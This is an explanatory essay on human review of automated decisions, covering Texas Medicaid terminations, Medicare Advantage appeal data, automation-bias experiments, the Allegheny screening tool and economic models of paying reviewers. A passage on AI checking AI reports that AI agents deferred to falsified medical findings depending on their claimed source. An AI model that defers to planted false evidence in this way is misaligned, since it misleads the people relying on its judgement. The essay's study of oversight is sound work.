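Texas gives people 30 days to return a renewal form. If TIERS has not recorded the form by then, it ends their eligibility without any action by a caseworker, according to the complaint by NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn. Households get 13 days' notice before their benefits stop. The groups also allege that the online portal often shows the wrong deadlines and sometimes tells people they have no documents to submit when they do.

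The software automatically ends a claimant's cover when the claimant misses a deadline, but the state misses deadlines too. By late August 2026 it was processing only 62% of Medicaid applications within the federal limit of 45 days, leaving the other applicants to wait longer.

Evidence is another barrier, because the organisation the person has to convince holds most of the records. The complaint describes Texans who sent in the documents the state had requested, but TIERS failed to recognise them and ended their cover for not sending them. A person in that position has to prove that the state's system lost their documents. An automatic receipt would help, and preventing the system from closing a case while any of the person's documents were still unprocessed would help more. Such a block should have prevented at least some of the wrongful removals that GAO describes.

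Often the agency could avoid asking people for information. Federal rules require states to try first to renew people's Medicaid from records they already hold. According to the complaint, 2.9% of Texans are renewed this way, compared with a national average of 32%. Four of the six states that GAO interviewed got permission to reuse income information from the last renewal for some people with little or no income, if electronic sources found nothing newer. GAO reports that this let the states renew more people without contacting them. Renewing from existing records has some of the better evidence among the designs discussed here, and it removes the form, the deadline and the upload. But out-of-date records will keep some ineligible people enrolled.

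When the agency does need evidence, a helper can make a great difference. In 2023 Texas wrongly enrolled Lilly Livingston in a limited programme of family planning and cancer screening. Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome, had recently had two major operations. Her mother called the attempt to fix the error "a nightmare", and a disability rights lawyer had to intervene with the state. Texas admits the wrong enrolment but says her Medicaid never lapsed, which the lawyer disputes.

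Noon, Livingston and the three Florida women all had specialist help. But these are cases that lawyers took on and journalists chose to report, so they can't show how often help succeeds. An agency could find out by offering an adviser to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing the results.

### Living with the decision during an appeal

Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines while she appealed, and agreed with her doctor to have fewer visits. The Medicare Rights Center, which advises patients, points out that people who win an appeal can usually get back what they spent on care, but those who can't afford to pay up front, or to risk losing, go without. The wait therefore discourages poorer people most, even if their cases are just as strong.

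Winning can't always undo the harm. The complaint about TIERS cites a news report on Harper Wilson, an autistic child whose family could not afford physical therapy after Texas ended her Medicaid. Her walking and balance fell about three months behind where they might have been, and she lost her place at the facility.

The obvious remedy is to suspend the decision until someone has reviewed it. In 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) found that 29 states had been checking Medicaid eligibility for whole households instead of for each person, so children could lose coverage when only their parents had become ineligible. About 420,000 eligible people in 28 of those states temporarily lost Medicaid. The other state fixed the fault before removing anyone. CMS made 15 of the 29 states pause removals for missing paperwork while they dealt with the problem.

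Suspending a decision during an appeal costs money, because some of the people who appeal are not entitled to the benefit. Suppose Pike's agency pays £100 a week and takes eight weeks to review an appeal. In the earlier example, 100 people appeal and 60 win. If the agency kept paying all 100 during the review, the 60 who win would not each be £800 short while they wait, and the 40 who lose would receive £32,000 in total.

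But if an appeal keeps the money coming, more people will appeal. If all 1,000 people whose claims the agency stopped appealed, the 800 who were not entitled would receive £640,000 during the reviews. That cost is a serious objection to suspending decisions during review where reviews are slow, but it would fall to £160,000 if the agency took two weeks. Suspension suits benefits better than medical treatment, since an insurer can't take back an operation if the patient loses.

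### Who appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means the doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. The insurers report their decisions to the federal government, so this is one of the few large systems where outsiders can see how many people appeal.

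According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%). Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or roughly 380,000, which is 9.3% of all denials.

The federal figures combine requests that insurers reviewed with AI and requests they reviewed without it. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they decide with AI. High overturn rates also predate today's AI tools. Insurers overturned 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, when appeals were also rare, according to the hospital trade body AHA's (2018) summary of a federal report.

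The 2024 figures leave the share of wrong denials very uncertain. Let *u* be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, and assume for now that every reversal corrected a wrong decision. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u*.

The share of denials that were wrong is 9.3% if every unappealed denial was right (*u* = 0), and 80.7% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones (*u* = 0.807). Insurers therefore wrongly denied between 380,000 and 3.3 million requests, and narrowing this range would require data beyond the appeal figures.

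The true share is probably well below 80.7%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But other factors also affect who appeals. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests from June 2024 for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) lists the results beside the average price that ordinary Medicare pays for each kind. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

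| Type of care | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

People appealed more often when the care was more expensive, perhaps because both the patient and the provider had more to lose. Insurers ended up reversing a similar share of denials for all three types of care, although appeals succeeded far more often for nursing care. Unappealed denials leave more uncertainty about nursing care, where between 17% and 95% of denials might have been wrong, compared with 13% to 36% for long-term care hospitals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) raises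 the same concern about the nursing care denials that nobody appealed.

A random sample of denials avoids this problem. Pandya describes one that the inspector general took from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts, and doctors where necessary, checked 247 denials by 15 of the largest insurers and found that 33 of the requests, or 13%, had met Medicare's rules. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 18%.

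If 13% of denials were also wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year, or 1% of all those they received. That would be at least 150,000 more than they reversed on appeal. The insurers' trade body complained that the 2019 findings were misleading because its members had approved 95% of requests the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Most requests are indeed approved, but that doesn't help someone who needed a treatment and didn't get it.

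### Why insurers reverse themselves

A reversed decision may have been right on the evidence the insurer had at the time. In *A WISeR Way to Reduce Medicare Waste + Ending Biden’s COVID Credits*, a defence of Medicare's AI pilot, Blase argues that most reversals happen because the doctor sent too little paperwork at first and supplied the rest later. Blase also cites the 88% of denials that patients don't appeal as evidence that prior authorisation works.

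Blase's claim about paperwork is unsourced but plausible, and KFF also mentions missing documents as a possible explanation. If it is true, even the 9.3% overstates how often insurers judged the evidence wrongly. But HHS OIG (2022) found that insurers had blamed missing documents for some denials when the records already in the file were sufficient. When a document really is missing, asking the doctor for it would usually be better than refusing the treatment and waiting for an appeal. The argument from unappealed denials is much weaker, because people also give up when they are ill, confused or short of money.

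Insurers may also reverse denials to avoid outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant the ones it gets. A high overturn rate would then partly reflect this incentive.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower rate of 67% for 2025, but the drop may not be real. The new figure comes from reports the largest insurers posted on their own websites, covers 69% of members, and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers may also have counted different levels of appeal.

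KFF also changed how it averaged overturn rates. Insurers published percentages without the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer by its membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other overturns 40% of 1,000. Together they overturn 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser may have lowered KFF's average in a similar way. It has one of the lowest overturn rates, and its members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so it counts for more when KFF weights by membership than when it counts appeals.

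The same KFF analysis offers some evidence that automatic referral to an independent reviewer helps people. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic referral. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at first appeals. The three groups of patients differ in age, health and the care they need, so referral may explain only part of the difference in overturn rates. Automatic referral spares people who lose a first appeal from finding the next channel themselves, but someone still has to make that first appeal, and in 2024 nobody did for about 3.6 million denials.

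## What a reviewer needs in order to investigate

Suppose Nora Pike's appeal reaches a reviewer. To discover that the payroll record in her file belongs to another woman, the reviewer has to see what went into the agency's decision, get evidence from another source, and have the time and knowledge to understand both. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision and some independence from whoever made it. If any of these is missing, the agency can still hold reviews, but they will miss many of its errors.

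### The record, and evidence from outside it

The reviewer needs the inputs, the model version, the rules and the output as they stood on the day of the decision. Suppose a clerk removes the payroll record from Pike's file in March, and the maintainers install a new model in April. A reviewer who opens the file in May finds nothing wrong, and when she runs the claim again she gets a score of 30. She can restore Pike's payments, but she can't tell whether the old score of 86 came from bad data or a bad model, so she doesn't know who else might be affected.

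Something similar happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a faulty tool showed child-welfare staff some wrongly calculated risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could study the episode because the county still had the scores its staff saw, but they could not reproduce the fault. Some inputs also came out differently on recalculation simply because the facts on file had changed. For example, staff might since have identified a different adult as the perpetrator.

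A perfect copy of Pike's file would still contain a real employer, real wages, and a surname and date of birth that match hers. The proof that the record is not hers is outside the file, with the employer or Pike, so the agency has to let reviewers phone people and accept documents that its software has no field for.

### Checking the file or deciding afresh

A reviewer can work in two ways, which find different errors. She can check whether the facts recorded in the file and the rules support the output, or she can gather evidence and reach her own conclusion before comparing it with the system's.

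| What went wrong | Checking the file | Deciding afresh |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a stranger's record | Usually misses it, because the file is consistent | Finds it, if the reviewer contacts the claimant or the employer |
| The system never collected a relevant fact | Misses it | Finds it, if the claimant can supply the fact |
| The model drew a wrong conclusion from accurate data | Finds it, if the reviewer knows what the facts should lead to | Usually finds it |
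| The system applied an outdated rule | Finds it, if the file shows which rule applied | Corrects the outcome, but may not reveal the cause |
| The rule itself is unlawful | Misses it, if the reviewer asks only whether the system followed the rule | Misses it too, unless the reviewer may question the rule |

Deciding afresh corrects more outcomes than checking the file, but it takes much more work and introduces some new mistakes, since two careful officials can disagree about the same evidence. It can also hide the cause of an error. A reviewer who phones Pike, believes her and restores her payments may never look at the payroll record, and then the maintainers won't hear about the faulty matching rule. For a decision as serious as stopping someone's housing benefit, it is probably best to decide afresh and then open the system's record to see where it went wrong.

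### Time, knowledge and authority

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops where experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. That allowed about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. Both approaches are sensible when time is short, but they don't help someone affected by an unusual error, such as a claimant who shares a surname and birthday with a stranger. The workshops were small, with four groups of three, and collected the experts' impressions instead of counting the errors they caught.

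Knowledge of the rules matters as well as time. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors among them. The workers caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules for counting emissions. They also rejected correct figures when they didn't understand them. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that depended on a technical distinction.

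Benefit rules are often harder to apply than the short instructions these workers had. A reviewer who can compare two documents will probably notice a mistyped date of birth, but she may not notice that the system failed to apply a legal exception for people who go abroad for medical treatment. Expertise seems to help a great deal. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among the more advanced trainees. The true effect might be much smaller, because the study had so few trainees and used written cases instead of real scans.

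Reviewers can have formal authority to override a decision but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the case. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

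The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Such a high rate of agreement is more suspicious if the system is often wrong.

### A second opinion

A second reviewer helps most when she forms her own view before seeing anyone else's. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 60% of errors. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors. If one reads the other's decision first and half the time endorses it without checking, they miss 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 28%.

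The real gain from having people work separately is usually smaller, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Two of Beck and colleagues' workers would probably both miss a subtle breach of the rules.

The EDPS considers sequential review, where one official checks another's work, well suited to administrative decisions because there is time to deliberate. It recommends separate, simultaneous judgements more for fast-moving settings such as air traffic control. But separate judgement seems better suited to appeals. Claimants appeal because they think the original decision was wrong, so the reviewer should form a view of the case before reading that decision.

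### Reviews that exist mainly on paper

The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from human oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Pike's case was unusual, but nothing in the data showed that, and the model scored it like any other. Other assumptions are that staff will know what to do, be able to do it and want to do it.

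The most harmful assumption is probably that human review can make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its suppliers expected doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

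Many British employers have made a similar mistake about their recruitment software. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on conversations with more than 30 employers. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

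In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

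The manager therefore gives the least attention to the people most likely to need it. If the tool has wrongly rated a good applicant red, the manager won't find the error by reading a few more green applications. The ICO wants employers either to give every candidate meaningful human consideration or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision.

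These findings come from employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across Britain. Volunteers may be more careful than average, though. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), offers a framework that can help explain why a particular review failed. In this framework, an overseer can spot a problem only if the relevant information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. To act on it, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. More authority might well have helped the Polish advisers, but it would achieve little for the hiring manager, who had the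 red candidates' answers available and didn't read them.

The framework also divides oversight into three layers, in which some people correct individual outputs, others look for patterns and repair the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring, where it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical, but not whether it led anyone to catch more errors.

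### How often people follow a wrong output

A reviewer can have the right information, enough time and full authority, and still agree with a system that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment that showed this clearly. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

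Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists had more reason to become suspicious than a benefit reviewer whose system errs in 2% of cases, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

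*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on questions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the lay people 75.5%. A control group who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. As with the radiologists, expertise reduced the errors linked to wrong AI suggestions, but many remained.

Small amounts of extra work can also make reviewers less likely to reject an AI's figures. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the other workers'. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a small bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

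The result matters for any agency that requires clerks to justify overriding the AI but not agreeing with it. That rule probably discourages justified overrides as well as careless ones. The agency could ask for a short reason in both cases, which would take a little time but remove the advantage of agreeing.

Reviewers may also fail to filter out unfairness. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

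None of these percentages transfers directly to a benefits office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Whether explanations or judging first can help

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main remedies into those that help people understand how reliable the AI is and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Explanations are the most popular remedy of the first kind, with mixed results. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was easy to understand but limited. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on how often people followed wrong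 labels.

Some kinds of explanation do better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow some wrong advice. Visual explanations helped only slightly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, found that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer, which is a different goal from catching errors.

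*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that suggests a reason for these differences. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the whole task alone. "High risk because of undeclared earnings" sounds convincing but gives Pike's reviewer nothing to check, whereas "High risk because of wages from this employer since 3 May" gives her an employer to phone.

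Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and the EDPS suggests it for decisions that are not urgent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) may help explain how it works. In that experiment, 27 people solved puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the AI was right.

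A firm view may therefore help a reviewer reject a wrong output, but it may also lead her to ignore a correct one. Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the output, so it can't show what they would have done if they had seen it first.

The main drawback is that a reviewer who judges first has to do the whole task herself, which loses most of the time the software was meant to save. That would be a serious problem for an agency that reviewed all 10,000 claims this way, but a much smaller one if it did so only for the 100 people who appeal.

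### Allegheny County, where staff departed from wrong scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores the risk in each report from 1 to 20. A fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 and compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

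The screeners often made the right choice despite a wrong score. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

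Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, which can expose a family to an unnecessary investigation. The highest band was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate overestimated reports. The tool flagged the riskiest reports as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake, a real but fairly modest difference.

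De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard about the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had time to look, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave only a score, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from reading the records. But the study was retrospective and uncontrolled, so it can't separate the effects of these conditions.

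A screener who pays attention to the call and the records will often disagree with a wrong score without suspecting a fault in the tool. The screeners' sound decisions in individual cases evidently did not alert the maintainers. De-Arteaga and colleagues speculate that the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

The screeners used the tool, so ignoring it does not explain why they were protected from its errors. Among reports that met the true threshold for a mandatory investigation, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

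Later research on the county is more mixed. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed with updated data that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners sent reports for investigation more often than junior and temporary ones, even when the reports had the same characteristics and scores.

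The county has since made the tool's output the default in more cases. The software now preselects a decision for reports at either end of the risk scale, though supervisors regularly override it, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a publication by the county's human services department. Families can't help catch a wrong score because they and their lawyers aren't allowed to know it, according to an Associated Press article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

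*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child welfare that randomised, family by family, whether workers could see an algorithm's output. Access to the tool reduced both harm to children and racial disparities. Workers also spent more of their discussions on matters that the tool's data did not cover, which is the kind of information a reviewer should add.

Other reviewers seem to get less from their scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and when they disagreed with a score, they pointed to the context it left out. They rarely changed a decision to match a score. It would therefore be difficult for a faulty tool to mislead these caseworkers, or for an accurate one to help them much.

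### AI that helps reviewers, and AI that checks AI

AI can also help reviewers. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. They caught most of these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% is probably an underestimate, because the cardiologists could not report hallucinations they missed.

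A similar assistant could help Pike's reviewer by searching a long file for contradictions, such as an employer that appears in one record and nowhere else. She could then verify what it found instead of being given a verdict to accept. It is less certain that reviewers would use such an assistant well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which is about the review of scientific papers, treats it as an open question whether reviewers catch an AI's errors or pass them on.

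An AI used to check another AI can also defer to bad evidence, though an agency might prefer it because it would be cheaper than employing more people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings that contradicted the views they had already stated of a medical image. How readily the agents deferred depended on the source to which the findings were attributed. The study cites an earlier experiment in which bad advice reduced people's accuracy whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI.

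This makes it harder to interpret one of the reassuring results from the cardiology trial, that AMIE corrected itself when cardiologists questioned it about a hallucination. A model that defers too easily might also abandon a correct answer when the doctor is wrong. *Trusting the Tool*, which examines language models that audit software for security flaws, tests remedies similar to those for people, including making the model commit to an answer before it sees another tool's evidence.

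A second AI that committed to its own answer first but read only Pike's file would probably still agree that she had a job, because it would find the same employer, wages and matching date of birth. It would be much more likely to find the error if it could look up her national insurance number in the tax authority's records.

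## How to pay reviewers when errors are rare

A reviewer may have the records, knowledge and authority to find the error in Nora Pike's file and still decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Economists have modelled this decision and found that the more accurate a system becomes, the more an organisation has to pay people to check it properly, at least if it pays them for getting cases right.

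### Why a rational reviewer accepts the output

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who can either accept the AI's output or work the case out herself. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H if she did the work. She receives a reward γ when the final decision is correct and a penalty β when it is wrong. If she does the work, the model subtracts λ for her time and effort, whether or not she gets the answer right.

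If she accepts the output, she can expect P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. If she does the work, she can expect P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Comparing the two and rearranging, she does at least as well by accepting whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If checking took no time or effort, the reviewer would accept the AI's decision only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as she was. If checking takes any time or effort, she will accept the decision at a somewhat lower likelihood.

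In the earlier example, 80% of the agency's stops were right. Suppose Pike's reviewer would be right 95% of the time if she phoned the employer, and that in the 15 minutes the call takes she could have closed three other cases at £5 each, so λ is £15. If a correct decision leaves her £20 better off than a wrong one (γ + β = £20), the last term is 0.75, and she will accept the output of any system that is right at least 20% of the time. She would phone only if the agency raised γ + β above £100. If 98% of the stops were right and her calls raised that to 99.5%, γ + β would have to exceed £1,000.

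This reviewer accepts the system's output even though she knows exactly how often it is wrong. She therefore doesn't have automation bias, and telling her more about the system's accuracy would not change her mind.

Small differences in skill can also change a reviewer's behaviour completely. With γ + β at £100 and the same £15 call, a reviewer who would be right 94% of the time accepts every stop, while one who would be right 96% of the time investigates every stop. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same kind of jump in a fuller model, in which workers choose how much effort to put into checking the AI's work. A reviewer who never overrides anything may therefore be only slightly less skilled than her colleagues.

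### The contracting paradox

When AI errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all her effort on outputs that turn out to be right, so keeping her alert takes more and more pay as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may rationally respond by delaying use of the AI, relying on it alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes related work from 2020, in which Athey and colleagues showed that workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI makes most of the decisions.

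Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI errs with probability *p*, and the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which her employer cannot see. In the simplest case, *e* is also her chance of catching an error, and the effort costs her *e*²/2, which we can treat here as pounds. A final decision is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *e*).

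Suppose the agency pays a reviewer a reward *R* for each correct final decision. The system errs in a share *p* of cases, and she catches a share *e* of those errors through effort that costs her the equivalent of £*e*²/2 per case. Her expected gain per case is *R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2. Raising *e* slightly earns her *Rp* per unit and costs her *e* per unit, so she stops at *e* = *Rp*. To get her to catch half of the errors, the agency must set *R* at 0.5/*p*, which is £5 when the system errs in 10% of cases, £50 at 1% and £500 at 0.1%. Her effort costs her only £0.125 per case at all three error rates.

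If the agency leaves *R* at £5, a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. When the system errs in 20% of cases, the reviewer makes a full effort and catches every error. When it errs in 10%, she catches half of the errors, and 5% of final decisions are wrong. Below 10%, further improvements reduce the number of wrong decisions, but she catches a smaller and smaller share of the errors. At an error rate of 1%, she catches one in 20. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by Guan and colleagues in which, similarly, the most accurate machine may not give the best overall results once people have responded to it.

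Yin and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on these particular formulas. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions, and the reviewer cares only about her average pay, the cost of keeping her effort above any fixed level grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Paying her only for a random sample of checked cases doesn't help, because the AI got nearly all of those cases right.

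More elaborate rules include bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on whether final decisions are correct, the cost still grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it grows at least as fast as log(1/*p*). That could be much cheaper than a cost that grows as 1/*p*, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/*p*) only triples while 1/*p* grows a hundredfold.

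This broader result is limited, though, because the proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An agency that knows its error rate can choose a rule for that rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, and the agency pays the reviewer £824 for each batch of 1,000 cases in which every final decision is right, and nothing otherwise. Her best choice is again to catch half of the errors. This gives her a 61% chance of the bonus, so the agency pays about 50p per case on average instead of nearly £500.

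But the agency has to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right, and if it could do that cheaply, it would hardly need the reviewer. She would also lose any reason to keep checking once she realised she had let an error through.

### When the employer stops paying for care

An employer can also respond by giving up on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always produces good work with high effort, and produces it with probability *q* with low effort. If the employer pays only for good work, the worker will choose high effort when the wage is at least (c_H − c_L)/(1 − *q*), where c_H and c_L are her costs of high and low effort. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, which widens the gap between the two costs and raises the wage needed for high effort.

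Suppose careful review costs a reviewer £3 per case, and careless review costs her £2 but still gets 90% of cases right. The agency has to pay £10 per correct case to get careful review. If AI cuts the two costs to £2.50 and £1, the agency has to pay £15, even though both kinds of review have become easier.

If a correct decision is worth £100 to the agency, careful review left it with £90 per case before the AI arrived and leaves it with £85 now. Careless review, for which it has to pay only £1, leaves it with £89, so the agency switches and ends up £1 per case worse off than before the AI. The reviewer loses the £7 per case she used to earn above the cost of her effort, and one decision in ten is now wrong.

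The switch depends on how much the agency values a correct decision. With these figures, an agency that valued one at less than £80 would not have paid for careful review even before it had the AI.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the agency plant errors in the reviewer's queue at a rate ρ and pay her a bonus *b* for each one she corrects. She then expects to gain ρ*be* − *e*²/2, so she chooses *e* = ρ*b*. The system's own error rate no longer affects her choice.

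If 5% of the cases are planted errors and the bonus is £10, the reviewer catches half of the planted errors, and the agency pays an average of 25p per case in bonuses (0.05 × 0.5 × £10). If she cannot tell planted errors from real ones, she also catches half of the real ones, as in every row of the table below.

| System's error rate | Reward needed per correct decision | Average reward per case | Rewards per real error caught | Average bonus per case with planted errors | Bonuses per real error caught |
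|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | £95 | £0.25 | £5 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | £9,950 | £0.25 | £53 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | £999,500 | £0.25 | £526 |

Planted errors keep the price of each check steady, but most checks still find nothing, so the cost of catching each real error rises as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, catching one real error costs £526, not including what the agency pays people to create the planted cases. That seems well worth paying to stop a family losing its housing benefit, but not to correct a £5 refund.

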